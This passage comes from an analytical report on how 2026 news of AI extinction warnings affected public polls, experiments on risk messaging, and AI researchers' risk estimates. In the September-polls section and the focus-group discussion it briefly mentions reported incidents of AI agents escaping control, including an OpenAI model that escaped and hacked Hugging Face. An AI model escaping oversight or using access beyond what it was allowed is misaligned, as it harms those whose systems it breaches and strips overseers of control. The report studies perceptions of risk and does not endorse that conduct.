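This explanation fits the order of events, since Sharma spoke just as opinion was turning and Coxon after it had turned, but so does the explanation based on the OpenAI incident. There are only a handful of such warnings to compare, and they differ in who spoke, what they said, which colleagues backed them and what else was in the news. Luck could also account for much of the difference, if a few early shares by prominent accounts led the software to show Coxon's post widely, but there is no way to test this.

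### Concern about extinction since 2023

YouGov has run the longest series of polls on extinction from AI, repeatedly asking Americans how concerned they are that AI might "cause the end of the human race on Earth". The table gives the share who were very or somewhat concerned. The second result comes from YouGov's *How concerned, if at all, are you about the possibility that AI* (2023) and the third from MarketingProfs' *How Concerned Are Americans About AI?*.

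| Date of poll | People asked | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| 3 April 2023 | 20,810 | 46% |
| 20 November 2023 | 1,989 | 43% |
| 27 November to 3 December 2024 | 1,110 | 36% |
| March 2025 | not stated | 37% |
| 27 to 30 June 2025 | 1,112 | 43% |

Concern about extinction from AI fell by ten points in the 20 months between the first reading and the third, although Hinton and Leike resigned and warned the public during that time and news coverage of AI grew. The second reading came three days after OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, which was one of the most heavily reported events in the industry's history, and concern was no higher than in the first. Heavy coverage of AI therefore does not reliably raise concern. Much of that coverage was about products, profits and boardroom politics, and may have made AI seem more ordinary.

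The rise from March to June 2025 is less certain. YouGov gives a margin of error of about 4 points for the June poll. If the March poll had a similar margin, the margin for the 6-point difference between them is nearly 6 points. A real increase is likely, but it could have been anywhere from almost nothing to about 12 points.

People who know more about AI or use it more tend to be more worried about it. In the poll from late 2024, 49% of those who said they knew a great deal about AI were concerned about extinction, compared with 36% of all respondents. YouGov found a similar pattern in 2023, with concern among 63% of people who used AI tools somewhat or very often and 37% of those who never did. This counts against the conjecture that everyday use makes people underestimate the danger. Users may be more worried because they see what the systems can do, but people interested in AI also read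 more news about it, and the polls do not separate the two explanations.

In early 2026 YouGov asked a broader question, whether people were concerned that "a technology" would end the human race, and 41% were. That was two points lower than the figure for AI in June 2025, even though anyone concerned about AI should also have been concerned about "a technology". Concern may have fallen slightly, or the vaguer wording may have brought fewer frightening examples to mind. The difference is also small enough to be chance.

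The largest change is that liberals have become more worried than conservatives about AI ending humanity. In YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, the share of liberals concerned about this rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% in September 2026, while the share of conservatives went from 45% to 44%.

YouGov's comparison doesn't show that Coxon's resignation caused the liberals' rise, although it was published in the same month. The interviews could have taken place before or after 8 September, and the earlier figure is from 2023, so the rise could have happened at any time in three years. At least some of the political gap was older than the resignation, since 46% of Democrats and 37% of Republicans were concerned when YouGov asked its question about "a technology" in early 2026.

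The amount of coverage cannot easily explain this gap. Outlets on the right gave existential risk more space between 2022 and 2024, though the figures from Allaham and colleagues cover many countries besides the United States. Party loyalty is a more likely cause. President Trump has played down the danger, and people often take their view of a disputed hazard from politicians they trust. The same warning could then raise perceived risk in one half of the country and have no effect on the other. People who worry about technology companies may also have come to call themselves liberal, which would have changed the makeup of the groups.

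### The polls of September 2026

Several organisations polled Americans in the weeks after Coxon's post. Anadolu Agency's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reports a survey of 2,064 adults that Public First ran for Politico. Reuters' *Americans grow wary as AI anxiety hits new high* (2026) reports a Reuters/Ipsos poll. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) describes an Economist/YouGov poll, and Quinnipiac University Poll published its results in *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

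| Poll | Date | Subject of the question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Politico/Public First | 13 to 15 September | risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity | 17% "almost certain", 20% "significant", 26% moderate |
| Reuters/Ipsos | 17 to 20 September | AI's impact on society | 39% negative, 11% positive |
| Economist/YouGov | 18 to 21 September | how serious the risks of AI are | "very serious" for 53% of Democrats, 45% of Independents, 29% of Republicans |
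| Quinnipiac | published 30 September | concern that future AI could threaten human survival | 38% very concerned, 35% somewhat concerned |

These results are well above earlier ones, but the pollsters asked different questions, so the figures are not directly comparable. YouGov found 43% concerned about extinction in June 2025, and Quinnipiac found 73% concerned 15 months later. The Argument's poll, from around the start of June 2026, found that 27% thought extinction likely, while 37% in Politico's poll called the risk significant or almost certain.

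Quinnipiac asked whether AI "could potentially threaten" human survival. People can be concerned about a potential threat without expecting it to happen, so more people will say they are concerned about this than will say they worry that AI will end the human race. YouGov also let people say they were not sure, and 11% did in November 2023. In Quinnipiac's poll, only 2% were neither concerned nor unconcerned. If most of the people who were not sure had chosen "somewhat concerned", YouGov's figure would have been closer to Quinnipiac's but still well below it.

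The answers in Politico's poll do not correspond to probabilities either. Someone who thinks there is a 5% chance that AI will destroy humanity could fairly call the risk significant, and so could someone who thinks the chance is 40%. The 17% who chose "almost certain" may expect extinction, or they may have picked the strongest answer to show how strongly they feel. The question also had no deadline, so someone who thinks machines will replace humanity in 10,000 years could have chosen the same answer as someone who expects extinction in 2030.

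The same poll asked whether AI leaders who warn that the technology could kill humanity believe what they say. About half of respondents thought they did, and 26% thought the warnings were marketing. Many respondents were therefore judging the speakers' credibility, not only reacting to how often they heard the message.

Pollsters asked the same question shortly before and after the warnings, or at least in the same year, in only two of these series. In one, by Reuters/Ipsos, the share calling AI's impact on society negative rose from 36% in August to 39% in September, which Reuters reported as the highest level since it began asking in March.

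A rise of 3 points is within the range that chance alone produces. The September poll had 1,277 respondents. If the August poll was the same size, the standard error of the difference, which measures how much it would typically vary by chance, is:

√(0.39 × 0.61 / 1,277 + 0.36 × 0.64 / 1,277) = 0.019, or 1.9 points

The rise is about 1.6 standard errors, below the two that researchers usually require. If opinion had not changed, a difference at least this large in either direction would occur about one time in eight. Because of rounding, the exact rise could be anywhere from 2 to 4 points, and weighting the answers to match the population makes the true standard error somewhat larger.

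The data also don't show that opinion stayed the same, since they are compatible with anything from a fall of 1 point to a rise of 7. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real rise of 3 points, the pollsters would have needed about 4,100 people in each month, and for a rise of 2 points about 9,200. A 2-point rise is quite plausible. The national figure would have risen by only that much if a fifth of adults had paid attention to the warnings and a tenth of those had changed their minds as a result.

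Quinnipiac asked the other repeated question and found no rise between March and September. In March 2026, 55% of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, well up on April 2025, according to Bloomberg's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026). In September the figure was 53%. In YouGov's polls, the share of Americans expecting AI's effects on society to be negative similarly rose from 34% in December 2024 to 47% in June 2025, and was 46% when YouGov (2026) asked again at the turn of March and April. Public opinion of AI seems to have worsened mostly in 2025, well before Coxon resigned. Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026), based on a survey from late June 2026, also found that concern about AI in daily life had grown over the years.

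None of these repeated questions mentions extinction, though. A person could become much more afraid of extinction in September and still expect AI to be useful at work, or could already have been so negative about AI that their answers had no room to change. The questions that do mention extinction have no comparable results from August, so the polls are consistent with either a sharp rise in p(doom) in September or no rise.

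### Cause and duration

Even a clear rise in estimates of the risk would not show that media attention caused it. Coxon's post, Hubinger's number and the news of the escaped agents came within a few months of one another, while the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI were calling for slower development. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 69% of respondents said they had followed news about AI companies making such calls. If these respondents were more worried than the rest, the news might have worried them, or worried people might be more likely to follow such news.

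Other countries do not provide a clean comparison because the warnings spread everywhere at once. YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* appeared in the same week as "a series of warnings" about the technology. The data-centre backlash was largely an American dispute, so it would be a less convincing cause if British concern rose along with American concern. The warnings and the incident would both remain possible causes.

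The polls are more informative about what people feared. In Quinnipiac's September poll, taken after weeks of news about a loss of control, 52% were more concerned about humans using AI to harm humanity, and 33% about AI agents doing harm on their own. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found in the same month that most Americans worried about AI models acting on their own to harm people. People who imagine a terrorist with an AI-designed virus and people who imagine a rebellious machine may both say that they fear for human survival, so it is not safe to read the 73% as agreement with Coxon.

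It is unknown whether the concern had faded by December, because the last of these polls came out on 30 September, when the story was three weeks old. It could fade, since the share concerned about extinction fell by ten points in the 20 months after April 2023, although no one had shown that AI was safer. The perceived risk of genetically modified food also declined once the coverage had passed. But there is reason to expect the concern to last longer this time, because it follows an actual event, the OpenAI incident, and because worry among liberals has had three years to grow.

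A later poll that repeated the September wording during a month with little AI news could help distinguish between the explanations. If concern had fallen while the facts about AI had stayed much the same, media attention would explain much of the concern in September. If concern had held steady, people might have learned something lasting, or the subject might have come to divide Democrats and Republicans, which could keep worry high in one party whatever the evidence.

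## Experiments on AI risk messages and public estimates

The polls of September 2026 could not separate the effect of news coverage from that of other events. Experiments can, because researchers can randomly choose which participants read an alarming article. The readers and non-readers should then be alike in other respects, so a difference in their answers that is too large to be luck must come from the article. Some researchers instead question the same people before and after they read, with no comparison group. This is cheaper, but it cannot show how much the answers would have changed without the article.

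Researchers have used both designs to study messages about AI catastrophe. None of the studies described here included a follow-up weeks later, so they measured changes that had lasted for minutes, or about an hour at most.

### Warnings about extinction and other worries

The largest experiments tested the common complaint that coverage of extinction distracts people from harms AI already does, such as biased decisions and misinformation. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, recruited 10,800 people for three online experiments between February and June 2024. The first had 3,000 Americans, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans. Each person was randomly assigned to read five headlines with opening lines about AI's existential risks, immediate risks or benefits, or to read nothing.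 The headlines came from real stories, which ChatGPT had rewritten in the style of the *New York Times* to keep the tone similar.

People who read the extinction headlines rated AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe. On a scale from 1 to 5, the rise was 0.28 points in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third, or 6–7% of the scale's range. The third experiment also used a scale from 1 to 10, on which the rise was 0.31 points, about 3% of the range, and was no longer statistically significant after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of hypotheses they tested. They had registered 69 in advance, so chance alone would make three or four look like real effects at the usual 5% threshold.

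The capability question is a poor measure of how likely people think a catastrophe is. It asked how likely it was that AI "will cause or be capable of causing" an outcome, so someone who learned what AI might be able to do could raise their answer without thinking a catastrophe any more likely. Hoes and Gilardi noticed this problem after the first experiment and added separate questions about how likely each outcome was within ten years and how serious it would be. However, the effect they describe as consistent is still the one on the capability question.

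The experiments showed no consistent sign that extinction headlines distracted readers from immediate harms. In the second experiment, readers of the extinction headlines rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, which narrowly missed significance after the correction. In the third, they rated it 0.11 points higher, a difference well within the range of chance. Participants rated immediate harms as more likely than catastrophe whichever headlines they had read.

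The review *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) treats the finding as evidence only that individuals are not distracted, because a person can take two dangers seriously at once more easily than a parliament can find time to debate both. Talk of extinction could still draw money, expertise and regulators' attention away from present harms, an effect that Domínguez Hernández and colleagues attribute to influential governance agendas.

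### Articles, tone and wording

Full articles seem to change opinions more than headlines do. In a May 2024 experiment, about 3,000 Americans read a one-sentence definition of AI, and some also read a mock news article of about 400 words on either its benefits or its dangers. Compared with a control group that read only the definition, people who read about the dangers rated AI's effect on jobs, health care and other areas 0.80 points lower on a seven-point scale, and their support for developing AI was 0.67 points lower. The article on benefits raised these measures by 0.40 and 0.24 points, so the article on dangers had two to three times as large an effect. The article on dangers also slightly reduced people's faith that science solves problems, an example of the spread to other subjects that Kasperson and colleagues described.

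The amount of text may explain part of this. An earlier experiment used only a one-sentence warning, though it mentioned the end of humanity. Support for developing AI was 55% among people who read the warning and 58% among those who read no message.

We can learn little about p(doom) from the mock articles, because the one on dangers covered topics such as errors, surveillance and students who no longer learn to write, and the researchers did not ask about extinction. They also removed anyone who spent less than 30 seconds on an article, a filter that could not apply to the control group. The control group ended up with 1,330 people and the other two with 829 and 877. If the groups started out equal in size, more than a third of the people given an article are missing from the results, and those who remained may have been more patient or more interested in AI.

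In *Is fear productive when communicating AI x-risk?*, Johanna reports a similar experiment that did ask about catastrophe. For a master's dissertation at Oxford, Johanna randomly assigned 1,200 Americans to read nothing or one of three articles on how advanced AI could cause a disaster through misuse or loss of control. One article was frightening, one was hopeful, and one moved from fear to hope. The frightening article raised ratings of the risk the most. Of its readers, 9% called existential risk "extremely high", compared with 2% of the control group, and they were a third as likely as the control group to call it "extremely low". Readers found the frightening article less credible than the others, which limited its effect.

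The articles differed in evidence as well as tone. The hopeful one described promising work on reducing the danger, which is a reason to think the danger is smaller, so the result does not show that fear distorted anyone's judgement. Johanna also wrote only one article of each kind, and cautions that the project tested too many things without robust hypotheses.

In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) gave people packets of articles that differed only in the words describing AI. In one version, nobody fully understands how AI models "think and make the decisions they do", while in the other, nobody fully understands "the mechanisms behind them". The experiment is a test of invariance, because the content is the same and the two groups' answers should match.

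Hou and colleagues collected 900 responses in the United States between January and May 2026 and kept the 815 from people who scored at least 7 out of 9 on a reading test. Describing AI in human-like language had little or no effect on readers' views about losing control of AI, the replacement of workers or the value of safety testing. A separate group of 97 read unaltered excerpts from three published articles about catastrophic risks, one of which compared AI with nuclear weapons. This group's views changed substantially after a single reading, and its members began to describe AI in more human terms themselves. Hou and colleagues point out that human-like language could still matter to people who meet it every day for years.

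### Asking the same people twice

Most of the studies that asked for a percentage had no control group. The Existential Risk Observatory, which campaigns to raise public awareness of AI catastrophe, began testing real media items in December 2022. It recruited 500 Americans and Dutch people, gave each group of 50 a different news article or video, and asked before and after how likely it was that AI would cause human extinction in the next century. The average rose from 13.5% to 20.3%.

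In April 2023 the Existential Risk Observatory tested seven more items on 350 Americans, again with 50 people for each. The average estimate rose in every group:

- by 11 points after an article in *Time* by Yudkowsky
- by 9 points after items from CNBC and CNN
- by about 8 points after items from *The Economist* and a Fox News video
- by about 4 points after a Fox News article and a second *Time* article, by Barten and Yampolskiy

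People's concern rose by 0.7 to 1.5 points on a scale from 0 to 10. The Observatory suggested that trusted outlets have more effect, since more than 80% of participants had some trust in the outlets other than Fox News, and only about 58% trusted Fox. Its own figures don't fit this well, because the Fox video raised estimates about as much as *The Economist* did, and two articles in the same magazine had the largest and smallest effects.

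Chance could account for the whole 7-point spread between the groups' average changes. If individual changes had a standard deviation of 20 points, which is plausible when some people go from 5% to 50% and others do not move, the average change for a group of 50 would have a standard error of 2.8 points. Seven groups of that size that all read the same article would then typically differ by 7 or 8 points from lowest to highest.

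The Observatory also counted how many people became more "aware", meaning that they moved AI up their list of likely causes of extinction or added it to the list. In the first test, 40% did so on average, ranging from 26% to 64% depending on the item. Anybody who became less worried counted as unaffected, so this figure would be above zero even if people's answers had changed at random.

For *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument*, AI Impacts asked 500 Americans in its main poll how likely it was that very advanced AI would cause humanity "to go extinct or be substantially disempowered". Each then read one of 11 short arguments and answered again. After reading, 65% gave the same answer, 20% raised their estimate and 15% lowered it. If people were equally likely to raise or lower their estimates, a gap at least this large between the two groups would occur about 7% of the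 time. The average estimate rose by about 1.3 percentage points.

The answer format strongly affected people's estimates. AI Impacts gave some people a text box, some a slider and some a row of buttons showing ranges. The slider recorded many more changes in both directions, probably because it is hard to hit the same spot twice. People who used the buttons started with much lower estimates, probably in part because the options "under 1%" and "1–5%" suggested that such answers were acceptable.

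Buttons that each cover a range of probabilities can also exaggerate a small change. AI Impacts treated a range as roughly its geometric mean, which is 2.2% for 1–5% and 11.2% for 5–25%, so an estimate that moved from 4.9% to 5.1% would have counted as rising 9 points.

A similar problem affects the most striking result from the Harvard University event of March 2026. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke for 13 minutes about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, his book with Yudkowsky. Greg Kestin of Harvard then questioned him for 35 minutes, drawing out his case and raising counterarguments, and the audience asked questions at the end. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares report that the median estimate among the 89 attendees who answered both before and after rose from 50% to 70%.

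Attendees chose from seven ranges, and the paper reports each range as its midpoint, so the median had to jump 20 points once the middle response crossed 60%. Most attendees (61%) chose the same range both times, and the mean rose only about 6 points, from 50.5% to 56.9%.

People who knew the least beforehand changed their estimates the most. The 15 who had heard a little about the subject raised their estimates by 12 points on average, and none lowered theirs, while those who had heard a great deal raised theirs by 3 points. Of the ten self-described experts, two lowered their estimates and none raised them. This would be expected if people were learning, but newcomers may also be the quickest to defer to a confident speaker.

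Kestin and Soares calculate that their data are 3,734 times as likely if the event tended to raise people's estimates as if rises and falls were equally likely. This ratio depends only on how many people went up (29) and down (6), so it doesn't show whether they changed their minds or were being polite. The audience had also chosen to attend an event about a book with that title, and only about half of the roughly 180 attendees answered both surveys. Forty people answered only the first, and if they left because the talk had not impressed them, the average overstates its effect.

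The question also told attendees to assume that AI companies would proceed largely unimpeded, so the answers are not unconditional estimates of p(doom).

### Arguments, authority and incidents

How convincing people find a message is a poor guide to whether it changes their estimate. As a control, one of AI Impacts' 11 arguments for danger said only that AI might contribute a lot to music production. Participants rated it the third most compelling, and it raised estimates more than two of the real arguments did. One participant rated an argument 4 out of 5 for how compelling it was, then cut their estimate from 26% to 0%. With about 45 people per argument, the rankings are mostly noise, but if the music claim got results similar to those of the real arguments, some of the change in estimates after those arguments is probably noise too.

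Tests of which messages people prefer do not measure how those messages change their estimates of risk. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, showed 1,063 Americans sets of four messages drawn from a list of 18, and asked them to pick the most and least compelling in each set. Messages about jobs and children did best, and those about existential risk did worst. The test was meant to help campaigners get people to sign petitions, and the result is useful for that. But someone bored by a message about extinction may still come away thinking extinction more likely, and the test could not have detected this.

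Citing experts seems to be a weak way to raise estimates. The argument from expert opinion did worst in AI Impacts' poll. In July 2026, Engagious ran focus groups that heard warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei. Liberals were fairly convinced and conservatives were not (*Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests*, 2026). Engagious then replaced the warnings with an account of the OpenAI model that escaped and hacked another company, Hugging Face. In August, new groups of conservatives and liberals found catastrophe much more plausible.

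Engagious gives no numbers and had changed other parts of the script, including an admission that the danger sounds like science fiction, so the incident may not explain the whole effect. But for anyone who distrusts chief executives, a real escape is better evidence than a chief executive's opinion. Most participants had not heard of the incident weeks after it became public, so many Americans may have first learned of it when attention surged in September. If so, those who changed their minds then would have been responding to evidence and not just to the volume of coverage.

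### Other reasons the answers could change

People who take part in studies often guess what the researcher hopes to find and go along with it. Wilson, who wants to build a mass movement for AI safety, asked 100 people, 20 of them friends and family, how a three-minute text on catastrophic risk had changed their concern. Seventy-nine percent said it had increased, four times the share who raised their estimates in AI Impacts' poll. The questions and texts were different, but for Wilson's participants, saying that the warning they had just read made no difference would have felt like a criticism.

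Asking people for an estimate before and after a warning also reveals the study's purpose to them. Random assignment does not fully solve this, because only the people who read the warning get that clue. A better comparison group would read something that looks like a warning but contains no evidence. AI Impacts' argument about music was roughly this kind of text.

Numbers in a message can pull people's estimates towards them, an effect called anchoring. Tversky and Kahneman spun a rigged wheel of fortune in front of people, then asked them what percentage of African countries belonged to the United Nations. The median answer was 25% among those who saw the wheel stop at 10, and 45% among those who saw it stop at 65. AI Impacts' argument from expert opinion cited expert estimates of the chance of extinction, such as 5%. A reader of the results suggested that anchoring was why this argument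 lowered participants' estimates, which had started at an average of 24% and a median of 11%.

That could be anchoring or good reasoning. Someone at 24% who learns that experts say 5% has a reason to lower their estimate. The same ambiguity arises when a reader at 2% raises their estimate after an article quotes Hinton's 10% to 20%. To tell the two apart, researchers could show some people an obviously unrelated number and others the experts' figure. If both moved answers equally, the experts' opinions would not explain the change.

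People in these studies also read far more carefully than they would at home, where most would have read only a headline or scrolled past. Hou and colleagues paid participants $16.50 for a session that averaged 38 minutes and tested them after each article. Several studies recruited through Prolific, a site that pays people to take surveys. One commenter on the Observatory's results warned that Prolific's users are unusually liberal and educated, and liberals have lately become more worried about AI than conservatives.

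News stories often quote a sceptic. The first round of the AI Impacts study happened to list counterarguments under each argument, and 21 of 40 participants lowered their estimates while 7 raised them. When AI Impacts removed the counterarguments, estimates rose overall. The effect of one-sided material may therefore shrink or even reverse in a news report that gives both sides.

### The size of the effect and how long it lasts

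The main results look like this, with effects on rating scales shown as a share of the whole scale:

| Study | Participants | Design | Question | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoes and Gilardi, extinction headlines | 3,000 and 4,800 | random assignment | AI's capability of causing catastrophe | +6% to +7% of the scale |
| Mock article on AI's dangers | about 3,000 in all groups | random assignment | AI's effect on areas of life | −13% of the scale |
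| AI Impacts, short arguments | 500 | before and after | probability of extinction or disempowerment | +1.3 points |
| Existential Risk Observatory, 2022 | 500 | before and after | probability of extinction within 100 years | +6.8 points |
| Existential Risk Observatory, 2023 | 350 | before and after | probability of extinction by AI | +4 to +11 points |
| Harvard event | 89 | before and after | probability if AI companies proceed unimpeded | +6 points |

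A single message about AI risk probably raises the average estimate by 1 to 10 percentage points immediately afterwards, among people who agree to read or watch it attentively. The true figure is likely in the lower half of that range, because the largest changes come from studies without control groups. In both AI Impacts' poll and the Harvard survey, most people did not change their answer.

Changes in probability are easier to compare as changes in the odds. In the Observatory's first test, the average estimate rose from 13.5% to 20.3%, which multiplies the odds by 1.6. That would be the correct update if the article had a likelihood ratio of 1.6. The Harvard average rose from 50.5% to 56.9%, which multiplies the odds by 1.3, and a rise of 1.3 points from AI Impacts' starting average of 24% multiplies them by about 1.07. None of these changes is obviously an overreaction for someone encountering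 the arguments for the first time.

Nobody has measured how long such changes last for AI risk. The Existential Risk Observatory cited earlier research in which about half of an effect persisted. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), which studied persuasion on other subjects, found that less of the effect lasted. Conversations with an AI shifted people's attitudes by 12.9 percentage points at first, but by only 1.9 points, about a seventh as much, when researchers asked again later. Human persuaders' effect fell from 7.3 points to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. A 7-point rise in p(doom) would shrink to 3.5 points if half of it lasted, or to 1 point if a seventh did.

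The effect on a whole country would be smaller still. If a story raised its readers' estimates by 5 points, a fifth of adults read it properly and a seventh of the change lasted, the national average would rise by about 0.14 points, which no ordinary poll could detect. A month of heavy coverage could raise the average much more if the effects of each story added up, but readers learn less from each repetition, and no experiment has exposed people to AI warnings repeatedly over weeks.

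The longest record of public awareness, kept by the Existential Risk Observatory, suggests that awareness of AI extinction risk builds up over time. The Observatory asks people to name three events that could cause human extinction within 100 years, without mentioning AI. About 7% named AI in December 2022 and 12% in April 2023, although the earlier sample included Dutch people and the later one did not. The share had doubled to 24% in a later survey of 300 people, described in *24% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk*. However, concern in YouGov's polls fell between April 2023 and the end of 2024. Years of coverage may have made many people aware that AI could cause extinction without persuading them that it will.

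## Whether news moves expert estimates

Experts know more than the volunteers in those experiments, so a single story should move their estimates less. But they also read far more about their subject, so they see more stories that could move their estimates. Medicine is a good place to look for the net effect, because researchers can compare doctors' estimates with death records.

In *Effects of expertise and experience on risk judgments*, Christensen-Szalanski, Beck and colleagues (1983) asked 23 physicians and 93 undergraduates to judge the risk of dying from several diseases. The physicians were substantially more accurate, but they still systematically overestimated the risks, though in a different way from the students.

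The researchers then looked at whether two kinds of exposure might explain the errors, namely how much medical journals had written about each disease and how often the person had met people suffering from it. Physicians gave higher estimates for diseases with more journal coverage, even after the researchers allowed for the true death rate. However, when they separated direct and indirect effects in a path analysis, the journal effect was too weak to distinguish from chance. The result for personal encounters was clearer, as people in both groups who had met more sufferers from a disease gave it a higher estimate.

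So the study is better evidence that experts are swayed by what they see at work than that they are swayed by what they read. With only 23 physicians, it could easily have missed a moderate effect of reading. Christensen-Szalanski and colleagues concluded that experts and other people may think in similar ways but make different errors because they come across different things.

Insurance underwriters also misjudge the risk of death, even though assessing it is their job. Wright, Bolger and Rowe compared them with university students in *An empirical test of the relative validity of expert and lay judgements of risk*. The underwriters did better on several measures, but the differences were small, and both groups overestimated how likely people were to die from the causes listed. Doctors and underwriters can learn from records of past deaths, but AI researchers have no such record for an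 AI catastrophe, so their expertise probably protects them less from such errors.

### AI researchers before and after 2023

Katja Grace's second survey of AI researchers took place in the summer of 2022 and her third in October 2023. The first major surge of news about AI came between them, with the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, Hinton's departure from Google and two widely publicised open letters about the dangers of AI. If news coverage raises researchers' estimates of the probability of AI catastrophe, the estimates should be higher in 2023 than in 2022.

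The table compares the two surveys, using figures from *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. "Human-level AI" means that unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers.

| Question | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Year by which human-level AI has a 50% chance of being feasible | 2060 | 2047 |
| Extinction or severe disempowerment from future AI advances | median 5%, mean 15.7% | median 5%, mean 16.2% |
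| The same outcome from human inability to control AI | median 10%, mean 20.5% | median 10%, mean 19.4% |
| "Extremely bad" long-run effect of human-level AI, such as extinction | median 5%, mean 14% | median 5%, mean 9% |

Researchers' forecast of when human-level AI would arrive moved by one year between the 2016 and 2022 surveys, then came forward by 13 years in the 14 months between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. None of the median risk estimates changed in those 14 months. The median for an "extremely bad" outcome was 5% in all three surveys.

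The means also rule out a large effect. The standard error of the change in the first extinction question is √(22.1²/149 + 23²/1,321), or 1.9 percentage points. It is that large because only 149 people answered the question in 2022. For the question about control, the standard error is 2.3 points. Together, the two questions are compatible with anything from a fall of 3 points to a rise of just under 3. By comparison, in an Existential Risk Observatory test without a control group, volunteers raised their average estimate by 7 points after a single article.

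The share of researchers who gave an "extremely bad" outcome a probability of at least 10% fell from 48% to 38% between the two surveys. The 2023 survey invited researchers from six publication venues instead of two, which could have changed the result. But where Grace's team checked, people from the original two venues gave very similar answers to the full sample. Both surveys could also have missed researchers with different views, since only 15% of those contacted in 2023 replied.

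One explanation for the pattern is that researchers responded to evidence and ignored publicity. They learned a lot from ChatGPT about how fast AI was improving, but much less about whether people could control a far more capable system. Their views of what would follow human-level AI also barely changed. In all three surveys, the median researcher gave a 20% chance that technological progress would become explosively fast within two years of human-level AI, and an 80% chance that it would within 30 years.

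But unchanged risk estimates are odd if researchers really expected human-level AI so much sooner, because an earlier arrival leaves less time to prepare. They may have thought that the extra attention to safety made up for the lost time. Or they may have kept repeating a familiar figure, such as 5%, without working out what a shorter timeline implied.

The forecast date may also have changed for reasons other than new evidence. The surveys also asked when AI would manage 32 specific tasks, such as writing a hit song. On average, those dates moved only one year earlier, and 11 of the 32 moved later. A one-year shift shortens the wait for a task six years away by a sixth, whereas the wait for human-level AI shrank by about a third. The broad question, which was also the most discussed in public, therefore moved more than most of the concrete ones. General excitement may have affected the answers,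 but researchers may also have concluded that one method could solve many tasks at once, which would bring the last and hardest tasks forward the most.

Researchers' low opinion of public alarm may have made them less responsive to it. In 2023, 55% said that people's concerns about future risks from AI were due largely or almost entirely to misunderstandings of AI research. The profession as a whole seems to have stayed calm after that. Karanam's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* reports that a University College London team surveyed more than 4,000 AI researchers and concluded that worry about the existential threat was not widespread, despite several years of alarming headlines.

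There is one sign of a change since September 2026. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports that more than half of the AI researchers in a new survey favoured slowing or stopping the development of frontier AI, the most advanced systems. In Grace's 2023 survey, 35% said they would be most optimistic for humanity's future with slower progress over the next five years, and 38% with faster progress.

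The difference between 35% and over 50% of the profession does not show that p(doom) rose, because the questions differ, the people who answered may differ too, and neither question asks for a probability. A researcher who has thought for ten years that the chance of extinction is 5% could have come to support a slowdown because governments now seem willing to arrange one.

### Asking the same experts again

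Grace drew a new sample each time, so nobody can tell from the surveys which individuals changed their minds. The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) surveys the same people repeatedly. It began in 2025 with 339 experts from computer science, the AI industry, economics and policy, together with superforecasters and members of the public.

In spring 2026 the panel answered a question for the second time, nine months after the first. It asked how important AI would be by 2040 on a ten-point scale that the statistician Nate Silver devised, in which credit cards score 7, electricity 8 and agriculture 9. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives the average scores:

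| Group | Summer 2025 | April–May 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

The public's estimates changed least, though a simple theory of media influence would predict the opposite. Superforecasters track evidence as a hobby or a job, and they had a lot of it to consider. Their estimates changed most, closing about half of the gap with the experts' estimates.

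Of the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, 74% stayed within one point of their first importance rating, while 15% (about 40 people) rose by more than a point and 11% (about 29) fell by more than a point. If large rises and falls were equally likely, a gap this large would occur more than one time in five, so much of the large movement may come from slightly careless answers in both rounds. Someone could also raise AI's importance from 7 to 9 because they expect it to cure most diseases, not because they think it is more dangerous.

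In LEAP's next wave, from 19 May to 10 June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked for the probability that AI would directly cause the deaths of more than 10% of the world's population within a five-year period. The answers depended heavily on how fast AI improves before 2030. For slow progress, the median expert put the chance at 1% by 2050 and 2% by 2100. For rapid progress, in which AI can match or surpass the best humans at both mental and physical tasks, the figures were 5% and 10%.

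Those answers can be used to estimate how much news about AI progress should change an expert's mind. Suppose an expert who agrees with the median sees a new model and decides that rapid progress is 20 percentage points more likely than they had thought, and slow progress 20 points less likely. Their estimate of a catastrophe by 2100 should rise by 0.20 × (10 − 2), or 1.6 percentage points. A rise of 10 points would need some other justification, such as a reason to think that rapid progress is more dangerous than they had assumed.

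The panel's answers can also be combined into an overall estimate of the risk. According to *Introducing LEAP*, in the first wave the average expert gave a 23% chance to rapid progress and 28% to slow progress, which leaves 49% for something in between. If the risk in that middle case is between 2% and 10%, the overall risk by 2100 is between about 4% and 8%. This estimate is rough because it mixes averages with medians, and one reader has disputed whether the Institute reported the 23% and 28% correctly.

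The experts' written reasons show that they use the news. Some who expected a government to restrict an AI model in the near future cited Anthropic's decision to withhold its Mythos model, which they took as a sign that AI had become dangerously capable. This is a reasonable use of a news story, since a company that gives up revenue probably has a reason. The panel's catastrophe figures cannot show the effect of the September warnings, because the panellists answered three months earlier, but the figures will be a good baseline if the Institute asks the same question again.

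### A tournament of argument
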